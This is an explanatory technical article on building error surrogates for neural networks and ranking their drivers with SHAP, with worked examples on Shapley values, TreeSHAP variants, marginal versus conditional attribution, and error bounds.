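# Using SHAP on surrogate regression models to rank what drives a neural network's errors

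## How an error ranking is made

An error ranking is an ordered list of the input properties that go together with a neural network's mistakes. A text model that answers 70% of its test questions correctly may fail mostly on long questions, mostly on questions in one language, or on no particular kind, and its average score doesn't show which. To find out, researchers record the network's error on each of many inputs, measure properties of those inputs, and fit a second, simpler model that predicts the error from the properties. This second model is the error surrogate, which papers also call a proxy model, a metamodel or an assessor. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) then divides each of the surrogate's predictions into one share per property, and the properties with the largest shares on average rank highest.

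The example throughout is an invented text model. Its test questions are either long or short and either contain rare words or do not, and the four combinations are equally common. Its failure rates are as follows.

| | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | 10% | 30% |
| Long question | 20% | 60% |

Overall, the model fails on 30% of the questions. Length adds 10 percentage points to the failure rate when the words are common and 30 points when they are rare, so it has no fixed effect. The length part of this example matches real results in *Too long; didn't solve* (2026), where the share of failures rises with prompt length at similar rates in five large language models (the networks behind chatbots).

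### From recorded errors to a sorted list

An error ranking starts with held-out inputs, which were not used to train the network. Errors on the training data tend to be low because the network was fitted to those answers. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows this gap in a model of hospital procedure times, whose error rose as soon as the data came from after the training period. *Evaluating Deep Learning Approaches for Predictions in Unmonitored Basins* (2024) uses an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory for long sequences, trained on daily river temperatures from 782 monitoring sites in the United States, and measures the network's errors at 580 other sites. The error analysis averages the predictions of 20 trained copies, since the errors of any one copy depend partly on its random starting weights.

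Each input then needs an error target, the number that the surrogate will predict. For the text model, the target is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

The surrogate also needs measured properties of each input. The 19 features of each question used in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) are fairly typical for text. They include the counts of characters, words and sentences, the mean word length, and the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by all words). The network itself need not receive these properties as inputs. A language model isn't given a word count, for example, but one version of the river network received all 274 catchment attributes that the researchers later gave the surrogate. The ranking leaves out any property that nobody measured, even if it strongly affects the error.

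Some feature lists include more than properties of the input. The metacognition study also measures the length of the model's reasoning, which is known only after the run. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which studies language models as graders of student answers, includes model size and sampling temperature among its 33 features. The top feature in such a ranking may therefore be a setting, or a symptom such as long reasoning, rather than a kind of hard input.

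The surrogate is fitted by regression, which looks for a function that closely predicts the error target from the properties. This function is usually an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups through yes/no tests, such as whether an input has more than 200 words or any word outside the 10,000 most common, and predicts for each input the average error of the training rows in its group. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows with random limits on the properties it may test. Boosted trees are grown in sequence, each one fitted to the part of the error target that the earlier trees failed to predict. XGBoost is a common implementation of boosted trees.

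Unlike a plain linear regression, trees can represent the extra error that length adds among rare words without anyone specifying it in advance. When a model can't fit such a pattern, its ranking can be wrong as well as its predictions. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the dependence less linear, a linear model gave more and more weight to irrelevant features.

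The next job is to check the surrogate on rows that it did not train on. The usual measure is held-out R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the surrogate's squared misses) / (sum of squared misses from always guessing the average error)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than the constant guess, and a negative value means worse. When several models have answered the same input, all rows for that input must be on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, the surrogate can score well by memorizing the input.

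The highest possible R² depends on the target. A surrogate that predicted the four failure rates in the table exactly would reach an R² of only about 0.17, because length and rarity don't fully determine whether a particular question fails. So a low R² on a right/wrong target does not prove that the surrogate was badly fitted, but it does mean that the measured properties, which SHAP will still rank, account for little of the error.

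The analyst then applies SHAP to the surrogate's predictions. For a long question with rare words, the exact surrogate predicts an error of 0.60, against an average prediction of 0.30. SHAP attributes 0.125 of the difference to length and 0.175 to rarity, using a formula that averages over the orders in which the two properties could become known. For tree ensembles, Lundberg and colleagues' TreeExplainer algorithm computes these values exactly and fast enough to cover a whole data set. To rank the properties, the analyst averages each one's absolute SHAP values over all inputs and sorts the results. In the example, rarity averages 0.15 and length 0.10, so rarity ranks first.

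Published rankings often express these averages as percentages of their sum. In *PHRBench* (2026), which tests how language models reason after false material has entered the prompt, total prompt length accounts for 20.75% of the sum across 24 features, and the next two features account for less than 9% each.

Averaging absolute SHAP values discards their direction, so a property that lowers the error counts as much as one that raises it. The average also combines the size of a property's effect with how often the property varies. *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a bilingual test for models that read text and images, reports a negligible mean absolute SHAP value for the presence of code in a question, and notes that only about 0.5% of the questions contain any. A property that rare could cause errors on nearly every question that has it and still rank near the bottom. Lundberg and colleagues therefore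 plot each SHAP value as a separate dot, which shows both the direction and the rare large effects.

Many studies report correlations alongside the SHAP ranking. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so any steadily rising relation scores 1, even if it is curved. In *BEAR-Bench*, the length of the reference answer has an average Pearson correlation of −0.152 with correctness, a weak tendency for longer reference answers to go with more failures. Spearman correlation can also compare whole rankings. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026), the importance rankings for five language models correlate at 0.86 to 0.95. A correlation with the error uses one property at a time, whereas the surrogate fits all of them together, so the correlations and the SHAP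 ranking can order the properties differently even when both are correct.

### What the error target changes

Suppose a network predicts a number and its test inputs fall into three groups. On group A, its predictions alternate between 2 too high and 2 too low. On group B, they are always 1 too high. On group C, they are exactly right for 19 out of 20 inputs and 10 too high for the other one.

| Average error | Group A | Group B | Group C |
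|---|---|---|---|
| Signed (prediction minus truth) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Absolute | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Squared | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A different group ranks first for each target. Signed error reveals the consistent bias in group B but misses group A entirely, because positive and negative errors there cancel out. Squared error emphasizes the rare large error in group C. A report on what drives the errors is therefore incomplete unless it names the target.

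Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, tested such choices on ten regression data sets. They trained surrogates on one version of the error, converted the predictions to another version, and compared the results with those of surrogates trained directly on the second version. When the target was plain squared error, surrogates trained on signed squared error did worse than directly trained ones on nine data sets and tied on the tenth. They suggest this happens because a surrogate's predictions shrink towards the average, which is near zero for signed errors, so the surrogate underestimates the size of the errors.

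They also defined a logistic error that levels off for large misses, scaled so that a miss of average size counts as 0.5. Surprisingly, surrogates trained on this error, with their predictions then converted to squared error, predicted squared error better than surrogates trained on it directly, with a net score of eight out of ten (wins minus losses). A few very large misses, probably mostly noise, seem to dominate the squared-error target. The models under study were tree ensembles rather than neural networks, and the test measured the surrogates' predictive accuracy, so it is only a reasonable guess that rankings suffer in the same way.

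In question answering, each answer can often be recorded only as right or wrong. *BEAR-Bench* fitted a separate logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, to the correctness of each of 16 models and averaged the SHAP results. Language models can also succeed on a prompt in one run and fail on it in the next. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) collects five answers to every prompt and gives each its own failure label. The share of failures among the five is a steadier target than a single label. In the invented example, using this share would raise the best possible R² from 0.17 to 0.5 if questions of the same kind all had the same failure rate and the five answers failed independently. Real questions differ more than that, so the gain would be smaller. An automated judge assigned the labels in that study, and one author scored 200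 responses blind as a check. Without such a check, the surrogate may rank the causes of the judge's errors instead of the model's.

Other studies have only one error figure per site or per data set. The river study used each site's root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss) as the target, which reduced hundreds of thousands of daily readings to 580 rows, with 274 attributes as possible explanations. Many different surrogates can fit so few rows about equally well. The researchers removed redundant attributes step by step and averaged the Shapley values of 100 refitted surrogates, which makes the ranking more stable but adds no rows. A per-site target also can't show which days are hard to predict, only which sites are.

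### Neighbouring methods with similar names

Three other analyses use much of the same vocabulary, and a high rank for length would mean something different in each of them.

The most direct method is to apply SHAP to the network itself. In *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026), a positive SHAP value marks an input that pushes the prediction towards "failure". Failure here means a dropped radio link, which the network is supposed to predict, so a prediction of failure may be correct. A high rank for an input such as length would mean that length affects the network's output, whether or not the output is correct.

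SHAP can also be applied to a surrogate that imitates the network's outputs rather than its errors. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) covers the case where the original model is a slow simulator. SHAP may need many evaluations to explain each case, and a fast surrogate makes them practical. Outputs are easier to predict than errors, because an error also depends on the true answer, including whatever is unpredictable in it. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, fitted a small decision tree to the outputs of a credit-default model and got an R² of 0.86. An error surrogate is unlikely to match that figure.

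The last related method is loss attribution, which divides the network's loss (the penalty for its errors) among its inputs. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) does this with a method called SAGE, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as a loss-based relative of SHAP. A high SAGE value means that the network predicts better for having the input, whereas a high rank from an error surrogate means that the size of the error varies with the property. An input that the network uses well everywhere therefore gets a high SAGE value, but it may have no bearing on which cases are hard. Loss attribution also cannot rank a property, such as word count, that the network does not receive as an input.

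A high rank for length means that the error surrogate's predictions depend heavily on length. Any conclusion about the network itself needs a separate argument.

### Where the practice came from

Engineers were modelling the errors of other models before SHAP existed. A detailed physical simulation can be too slow to run thousands of times, so they replace it with a faster approximation and estimate the approximation's error. Researchers in design optimisation modelled this error as a function of the simulation's input parameters. Drohmann and Carlberg's ROMES method predicted it from a few indicators that the user picked by hand. *Error modeling for surrogates of dynamical systems using machine learning* (Trehan, Carlberg and Durlofsky, 2016) replaced the hand-picked indicators with a large set of features, which it gave to random forests and to LASSO, a linear regression that sets many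 coefficients to zero. These models predicted the error of a fast, approximate simulation of oil and water flowing underground.

They wanted to correct the simulation, not to rank the causes of its errors. Two of their conventions can confuse readers from machine learning. They use "surrogate" to mean the low-compute, approximate simulation whose errors they study, and they subtract the approximation from the truth, so a positive error means the prediction was too low. They also warn that some errors oscillate with the input parameters, so they took their features from the workings of the approximate simulation. Error surrogates built only on input properties lack this help with oscillating errors.

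The method also draws on surrogate trees. Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained neural networks in 1996 so that people could see roughly what the networks computed, and Bastani and colleagues developed the idea in 2017 as "model extraction". In a survey of such methods, Hall advised always checking a surrogate tree with an error measure such as R², because little theory guarantees that it represents the original model. He also ranked the features of a boosted-tree model by mean absolute Shapley value. *Using an Explainable Machine Learning Approach to Characterize Earth System Model Errors* (Silva, Hardin and Keller, 2022) combined these ideas in earth science by applying XGBoost and SHAP to the lightning errors of a NASA simulation.

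## How Shapley values turn a surrogate into a ranking

SHAP divides a prediction using a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might share it. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. Suppose the partners in a venture join one at a time, and each receives the increase in earnings that follows from joining. A partner's share then depends on who joined earlier, so the rule defines the partner's Shapley value as the average of that share over every possible order of joining.

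For player i among M players, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of players in the group, and the value function v(S) is what the group earns by itself. The right-hand bracket is therefore what i adds to S. The fraction before it is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. With two players there are two orders, so each fraction is ½.

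Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) sets out in full. Efficiency means that the values add up to what the whole group earns, minus what the empty group earns. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every group get equal values. The null-player property means that anyone who adds nothing to any group gets zero. Additivity means that if the earnings in one game are the sum of the earnings in two others, each player's value in that game is the sum of their values in the other two.

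### From games to predictions

Lundberg and Lee named SHAP and gave its standard definition in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), although Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used Shapley values to explain predictions in 2010. For an error surrogate, the players are the input properties, and v(S) is the surrogate's expected prediction when only the properties in S are known. When no properties are known, v is the average prediction, and when all are known, it is the prediction for that input. Some older uses of Shapley values refit the model on every subset of its features, whereas SHAP keeps the one fitted surrogate and averages over the unknown properties.

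Suppose another network estimates how many minutes people need to read a text. A surrogate predicts the network's absolute error in minutes: 2 for short texts with common words, 4 for long texts with common words, 3 for short texts with rare words and 9 for long texts with rare words. All four kinds of text are equally frequent, so the average prediction is 4.5.

The surrogate predicts 9 for a long text with rare words. If only the length is known, the expected prediction is the average over common and rare words, (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. If only the rarity is known, it is the average over short and long texts, (3 + 9)/2 = 6. Length raises the prediction from 4.5 to 6.5 when it comes first, a gain of 2, and from 6 to 9 when it comes after rarity, a gain of 3. The SHAP value of length is the average of these gains, 2.5. Rarity adds 1.5 when it comes first and 2.5 when it comes after length, so its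 SHAP value is 2.0. The two SHAP values add up to the difference between 9 and 4.5, as efficiency requires.

The same steps give the other rows.

| Text | Predicted error | SHAP value of length | SHAP value of rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, common words | 2 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Long, common words | 4 | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| Short, rare words | 3 | −2.5 | +1.0 |
| Long, rare words | 9 | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | | 2.0 | 1.5 |

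Length therefore ranks first. Efficiency holds for any surrogate, even one that predicts the network's errors badly, so Shapley values that add up correctly are not evidence of a good fit.

Tree libraries also print their own importance scores, which can mislead. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with two small trees that predict disease risk. In the first tree, the risk is 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The second tree adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough, so cough matters more than before and more than fever. A common score called gain adds up how much each property's splits reduce the training error. Cough's share of the gain falls from 67% in the first tree to 44% in the second, behind fever, because the second tree tests cough earlier. Mean absolute SHAP puts cough first.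 This follows from what Lundberg and Lee call consistency, which means that if a change to the model raises what a property adds to every group, its SHAP value can't fall.

### Filling in the absent properties

The expected prediction "when only the length is known" has two meanings, which differ when the properties are related. Suppose the surrogate still predicts 2, 4, 3 and 9, but long texts now tend to have rare words. Short texts with common words make up 40% of the data, long texts with rare words another 40%, and the two mixed kinds 10% each. The average prediction is now 5.1.

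Marginal SHAP fills in an absent property from the whole data set. Half of all texts have rare words, so a long text of unknown rarity still gets (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. Conditional SHAP fills it in from texts that match what is known. Among long texts, 80% have rare words, so the expected prediction is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 9 = 8. In symbols, with x for the input's known values and X for values drawn from the data:

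- Marginal: v(S) = the average of f(x on S, X elsewhere) over all the data
- Conditional: v(S) = the average of f(X) over data where X equals x on S

For the long text with rare words, marginal SHAP assigns 2.2 to length and 1.7 to rarity, while conditional SHAP assigns 2.05 and 1.85. If length and rarity were independent, the two versions would agree, as they do in the table above.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but then simplified the computation by assuming independent features, which yields the marginal version. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal version is itself the right definition. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, so a property's importance should reflect what happens to the output when someone sets that property and leaves the others alone. Their example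 is a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, on data where the two are always equal. Conditional SHAP gives the ignored input half the credit. The null-player property doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the value function v, and knowing the ignored input changes v under the conditional average.

Aas, Jullum and Løland objected to this argument, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, because marginal SHAP evaluates the model on combinations that never occur in the data. Conditional SHAP avoids such combinations but requires modelling how the properties depend on each other. Olsen and colleagues found in simulations that methods that assumed nearly the right form for this dependence were the most accurate. When the form is unknown, they recommend generative models, or regressions of the same type as the model under study. *Problems with Shapley-value-based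 explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats both the unrealistic inputs and the extra modelling as serious difficulties.

For an error ranking, marginal SHAP is the better guide to which properties the surrogate's formula uses, while conditional SHAP comes closer to showing what a property reveals about the predicted error, including indirectly through other properties. Analysts should label a ranking with the version they used.

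### How TreeSHAP avoids the subsets

The number of subsets doubles with every added property. The 19 text properties in the metacognition study have 524,288 subsets, and the river study's 274 catchment attributes have more than 10⁸², too many for any computer to go through.

For any single subset S, v(S) is easy to calculate when the surrogate is a decision tree. The calculation starts at the top of the tree and follows the branch that the input takes wherever a node tests a known property. Where a node tests an unknown property, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. The weighted average of the leaf values reached is v(S).

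TreeSHAP, the algorithm inside TreeExplainer, gets the same Shapley values by working through the leaves instead of the subsets. Only the few properties tested on the path to a leaf can affect whether an input reaches it. For each of these properties, the algorithm records two numbers. The first, used when the property is known, is 1 if the input passes the path's tests on that property and 0 if it doesn't. The second, used when the property is unknown, is the share of training rows that pass. The algorithm also tracks what proportion of all subsets flows down to each node, separately for each subset size because the Shapley fractions depend on size.

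At each leaf, the algorithm takes one property at a time out of these counts. What remains is the weight of the subsets that lack that property. The property then receives:

leaf prediction × weight × (the input's 1 or 0 − the share of training rows)

In the original example, where all four kinds of text are equally frequent, the credit to length for the long text with rare words builds up as follows.

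| Leaf | Prediction | Weight | Input minus training share | Credit to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, rare | 9 | 0.75 | 1 − 0.5 | 3.375 |
| Long, common | 4 | 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short, rare | 3 | 0.75 | 0 − 0.5 | −1.125 |
| Short, common | 2 | 0.25 | 0 − 0.5 | −0.25 |

The weight of 0.75 is the average of two values. When rarity is unknown, the value is 0.5, the share of training rows that pass the rarity test. When rarity is known, it is 1, because the input passes the test. The credits add up to 2.5, as before. For an ensemble, the algorithm adds up the results from each tree, which additivity permits.

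The running time no longer depends on the number of subsets. It is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues reported taking 0.08 seconds to explain an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. Methods that treat the model as a black box are much slower. For a kidney-disease data set with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that such methods would need almost two days of processor time to reach a low sampling error.

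### Two variants with different answers

The procedure above is path-dependent TreeSHAP. Its weakness is its reliance on training shares. Each node below the top of the tree holds only the training rows that earlier tests sent to it, so its shares already reflect those tests. When the properties are related, the Shapley values therefore depend on which property the tree happened to test first.

In the earlier data, where long texts tend to have rare words, a tree can test length and rarity in either order and predict exactly the same errors. The methods give these values for the long text with rare words.

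| Method | Length | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Conditional SHAP | 2.05 | 1.85 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, length tested first | 2.95 | 0.95 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, rarity tested first | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The two surrogates make identical predictions, but their feature rankings also differ over the whole data set. Length leads rarity by 2.45 to 1.23 in mean absolute SHAP if the tree tests length first, and rarity leads by 2.10 to 1.64 if it tests rarity first. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, found the same behaviour in a pair of trees that also fitted the training data about equally well at each split. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, proved that the path-dependent values need not approach the marginal ones even with unlimited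 data. An ensemble mixes trees with different orders of tests, which may reduce the problem but isn't guaranteed to remove it. The algorithm computes the values without sampling error, but for a value function that depends on the layout of the tree.

Interventional TreeSHAP, the other variant, computes marginal SHAP. Instead of the training shares, it uses a background sample of rows from the data and compares the input with one background row at a time. When the input and the background row would take the same branch, the algorithm follows it. When they would take different branches, it follows both, using the input's branch for subsets in which the property is known and the background row's branch for the rest. At each leaf, it counts the properties that separated the two rows along the path and how many of those had the input's branch followed. These two counts determine the Shapley weight.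 The algorithm then averages the results over all background rows. Two trees with identical predictions always get identical values.

Using background data takes time proportional to T × R × L, where R is the number of background rows. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 rows, and Filom and colleagues cite a recommendation of 100 to 1,000 in the software's documentation. At depth 10, going by the formulas alone, 200 rows take about twice as long as the path-dependent variant and 1,000 rows about ten times as long. The time saved by using a small sample isn't worth the loss of accuracy, though, because the squared error of the estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/R, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rows. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, FastPD, prepares each tree once with the background data and then looks up the answers, so its running time grows with the sum of background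 rows and explained rows instead of their product.

The default variant differs between programs. According to Filom and colleagues, the SHAP library had made the interventional variant its default by 2023, whereas Liu and colleagues say the boosted-tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent one. Two analysts with the same surrogate can therefore get different rankings even if both keep the default settings.

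The units of the SHAP values also matter when the surrogate predicts whether the network is right or wrong. Boosted classifiers sum their trees' outputs in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, and the plain SHAP values are in those units. Adding 1.0 in log-odds raises a failure rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 5% only to about 13%, so a ranking in log-odds can differ from one in percentage points. The path-dependent algorithm has no simple correction for this. The interventional algorithm can compute SHAP values for the probabilities directly because it handles one background row at a time.

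### What the average leaves out

*φ-Table* (2025) notes that global SHAP reports still usually rank features by average magnitude, without summarizing direction or uncertainty.

A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value can completely fail to reflect interactions. In the reading-time example, with the four kinds of text equally frequent, length adds 2 minutes of error when the words are common and 6 when they are rare. Suppose a second surrogate predicts errors of 1, 5, 4 and 8 minutes for the same four kinds, so that length always adds 4 minutes and rarity always adds 3. Both surrogates give mean absolute SHAP values of 2.0 for length and 1.5 for rarity. Someone who saw only the ranking could not tell that combining long text with rare words adds extra error in the first surrogate but not in the second.

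The information is lost in two stages. First, as Liu and colleagues explain, a marginal SHAP value is the property's own effect plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in, such as half of an interaction between two properties or a third of one among three. For the long text with rare words, length has an effect of 2 and the interaction is 1, so length gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. For the long text with common words, the interaction is −1, so length gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Second, averaging over the data cancels the +0.5 and −0.5.

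A dependence plot makes the interaction visible again. It shows each input as a dot, with the property's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the example, long texts would appear at two heights, 1.5 and 2.5, whereas in an additive surrogate they would all appear at the same height. Lundberg and colleagues' model of death risk shows this kind of vertical spread at a systolic blood pressure of 180, because high pressure adds more risk in younger people than in older ones. SHAP interaction values, which their 2018 paper introduced, separate each property's own effect from its share of each pairwise interaction. They take roughly M times as long to compute as ordinary SHAP values, where M is the number of properties. Liu and colleagues prefer to report all the effects and interactions separately instead of any SHAP value, and FastPD can compute them. With dozens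 of properties that is too much to read, so a practical compromise is to check interactions among the few that rank highest.

The direction of a feature's effect is easier to recover. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) fits regression models as stand-ins for reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during its training. Alongside mean absolute SHAP, it reports a correlation to show whether higher values of a feature go with higher or lower SHAP values. Averaging the signed SHAP values would not show this in the example, because they average zero for each property. The correlation is enough when the relation rises or falls steadily, but it can be near zero when the relation is U-shaped, like the one between body mass index and mortality in Lundberg and colleagues' data. In that case, the plot is needed to show the relation.

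Prevalence has the largest effect on the order of a typical list, and for a yes/no property the size of that effect follows from a short formula. Suppose the property is present in a share p of the inputs and adds d to the predicted error wherever it occurs, whatever the other properties are. For an additive effect like this, Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives a marginal SHAP value of d × (value − average value). The value is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, and its average is p. Inputs with the property therefore get d(1 − p), and those without it get −dp. Weighting the absolute sizes by how often each case occurs gives:

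mean absolute SHAP = p × (1 − p)|d| + (1 − p) × p|d| = 2p(1 − p)|d|

Compare a rare, severe problem with a common, mild one.

| | Rare, severe | Common, mild |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs with the property (p) | 5% | 50% |
| Error it adds (d) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| SHAP value when present | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.095 | 0.15 |
| Contribution to the average error (p × d) | 0.05 | 0.15 |

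The rare problem ranks lower although it adds more than three times as much error where it occurs. It would have to add about 1.6 to rank equally if it remained as rare.

Sundararajan and Najmi had objected to a related result, in which two inputs that enter a function in the same way get different SHAP values because one of them has the rarer value. Janzing and colleagues saw nothing wrong with this, arguing that a value further from its average does more to explain why a prediction is unusual. This is a fair defence of individual SHAP values, but it does not make their average a measure of severity.

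Mean absolute SHAP also does not measure how much total error a property accounts for, though it happens to give the same order in this table. The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a property present in 95% of inputs scores the same as one with an equal effect present in 5%. If the common property adds 0.3, its mean absolute SHAP is only 0.0285, yet it accounts for 0.285 of the average error, more than either problem in the table. An analyst who wants to reduce total error could miss it, because a property that almost every input shares explains little of the difference between predictions.

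The remedy is to report effect size and frequency in separate columns. For a yes/no property, the effect size is the mean SHAP value of the inputs that have the property minus the mean of those that don't. In the additive case this difference is d(1 − p) + dp = d, so it doesn't depend on prevalence. In the reading-time example it is 4 minutes for length, the average of 2 and 6. Multiplying the effect size by the frequency gives the property's contribution to the average error. For a numeric property such as word count, two numbers can't replace the dependence plot, which shows the range of the SHAP values and how many inputs lie at the far end.

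## What the surrogate can say about the network

Effect sizes, frequencies and mean absolute SHAP values all describe the error surrogate. Moving from them to a claim about the network, such as "this model has trouble with rare words", takes four steps. If any step fails, the ranking can look tidy but be wrong about the network.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| From the network to its recorded errors | Correct reference answers, reliable scoring, and test inputs like those the claim is about |
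| From the errors to the surrogate | Predictions close to the true expected error at every combination of properties that SHAP tries |
| From the surrogate to SHAP values | A stated version of SHAP and enough background rows |
| From SHAP values to the claim | Evidence that the error is the network's fault and that the property itself matters |

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* reports a blind check of its automated judge, in which the judge and the human scorer agreed on only 80.0% of the responses. A ranking built on the judge's labels could therefore partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

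SHAP also divides only the surrogate's predictions among the properties, so any part of the network's error that the surrogate misses isn't assigned to a property. The surrogate in the river-temperature study had an R² of 0.19. Percentage rankings don't show how much the surrogate misses, because the percentages add up to 100 however little of the error it predicts.

### How far off a SHAP value can be

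Let m be the true expected error for each combination of properties, and g the surrogate's prediction. Suppose that g is within ε of m at every combination where SHAP evaluates it, and call the difference d = g − m. Because Shapley values are additive, or linear, the mistake in a SHAP value is the SHAP value of d, and its size has a limit:

1. For any group of known properties, the value function of d is an average of numbers between −ε and ε, so it lies in that range too.
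2. What a property adds to a group is the difference between two such averages, so it lies between −2ε and 2ε.
3. A SHAP value is a weighted average of these additions, so it is off by at most 2ε.
4. Taking absolute values and averaging over the inputs can't enlarge the mistake, so mean absolute SHAP is also off by at most 2ε.

One property's figure could be 2ε too high and another's 2ε too low, so if two mean absolute values are less than 4ε apart, the bound doesn't determine which property ranks higher. In the reading-time example, the values are 2.0 for length and 1.5 for rarity, so the bound guarantees their order only if the surrogate is everywhere within 0.125 minutes of the true expected error. With only two properties, the mistakes partly cancel, and 0.25 minutes is enough. The argument holds for marginal and conditional SHAP, but not for path-dependent TreeSHAP, whose values also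 depend on the layout of the trees.

*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) uses the same linearity to divide credit for an image generator among the people who supplied its training data. It fits boosted trees to a fast approximation of the value of each group of contributors, then applies TreeSHAP to them. The error in the result has two parts, the trees' error in fitting the approximation and the gap between the approximation and the intended value. In artificial games with ten players and 512 sampled groups, the trees gave a total error of 0.010, against 0.085 for a standard sampling method. But Lu and colleagues could choose their training groups and sampled them in the proportions given by the Shapley formula, whereas an error surrogate has to learn from whatever combinations of properties the test inputs contain.

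A good held-out R² doesn't guarantee a small ε, because R² averages the misses over real inputs, whereas ε is the worst miss over everything SHAP evaluates. Marginal SHAP evaluates many combinations that rarely occur. Suppose nearly all long texts have rare words and almost no short ones do. Surrogate A predicts the reading-time error from length alone, and surrogate B predicts it from rarity alone.

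| | Share of texts | True expected error | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, common words | 49.5% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long, common words | 0.5% | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Short, rare words | 0.5% | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Long, rare words | 49.5% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| R² for the expected error | | | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mean absolute SHAP of length | | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP of rarity | | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

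Both surrogates fit almost perfectly, but they give opposite rankings, and neither gets the sizes of the attributions right. When marginal SHAP treats the word rarity of a long text as unknown, it fills in common words half the time, although only one long text in a hundred has them. Surrogate A is off by 5 minutes for long texts with common words.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, proved a general version of this. Two models can have an arbitrarily small mean squared difference on real data while their marginal SHAP values stay far apart. Conditional SHAP avoids this problem because it averages only over combinations that occur, so its mean absolute values are off by no more than the root mean squared difference between g and m on real data. However, Miroshnikov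 and colleagues call exact conditional values infeasible with many properties, and every approximation adds its own error.

### Two causes of a low R²

A surrogate may predict badly because the errors are partly random, so that the same prompt fails in one run and succeeds in the next. It may also predict badly because the errors depend on properties that nobody measured. More properties would help only in the second case. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* gives each prompt its own failure probability, and the variance of a right/wrong target then splits into three parts:

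total variance = random variation between runs of the same prompt + stable differences that the measured properties miss + stable differences that they explain

For the text model that fails on 30% of its questions, the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Length and rarity explain 0.035 of this, which gives the R² of about 0.17 mentioned earlier. The other 0.175 could be entirely random, or it could include large differences between questions of the same length and rarity.

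| | All questions of a kind fail equally often | Questions of a kind differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | 0.175 | 0.105 |
| Differences missed by length and rarity | 0 | 0.070 |
| Differences explained by length and rarity | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| R² of the best surrogate using length and rarity | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Highest R² with any properties | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The analyst can tell these cases apart by running the model twice on every question, independently, and correlating the two sets of right/wrong results. Only stable differences between questions make the two runs agree more than chance would, so this correlation estimates the ceiling, the highest R² that any surrogate could reach. In the table it would be 0.17 in one case and 0.50 in the other. More runs make the estimate steadier. If the model fails a question k times in r runs, k(r − k) / (r(r − 1)) estimates that question's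 random variance, and the average over all questions estimates the first part of the sum. Two failures in five runs, for example, give 2 × 3 / 20 = 0.3. The gap between the surrogate's R² and the ceiling is the share of variance that missing properties or a better-fitted surrogate could still explain.

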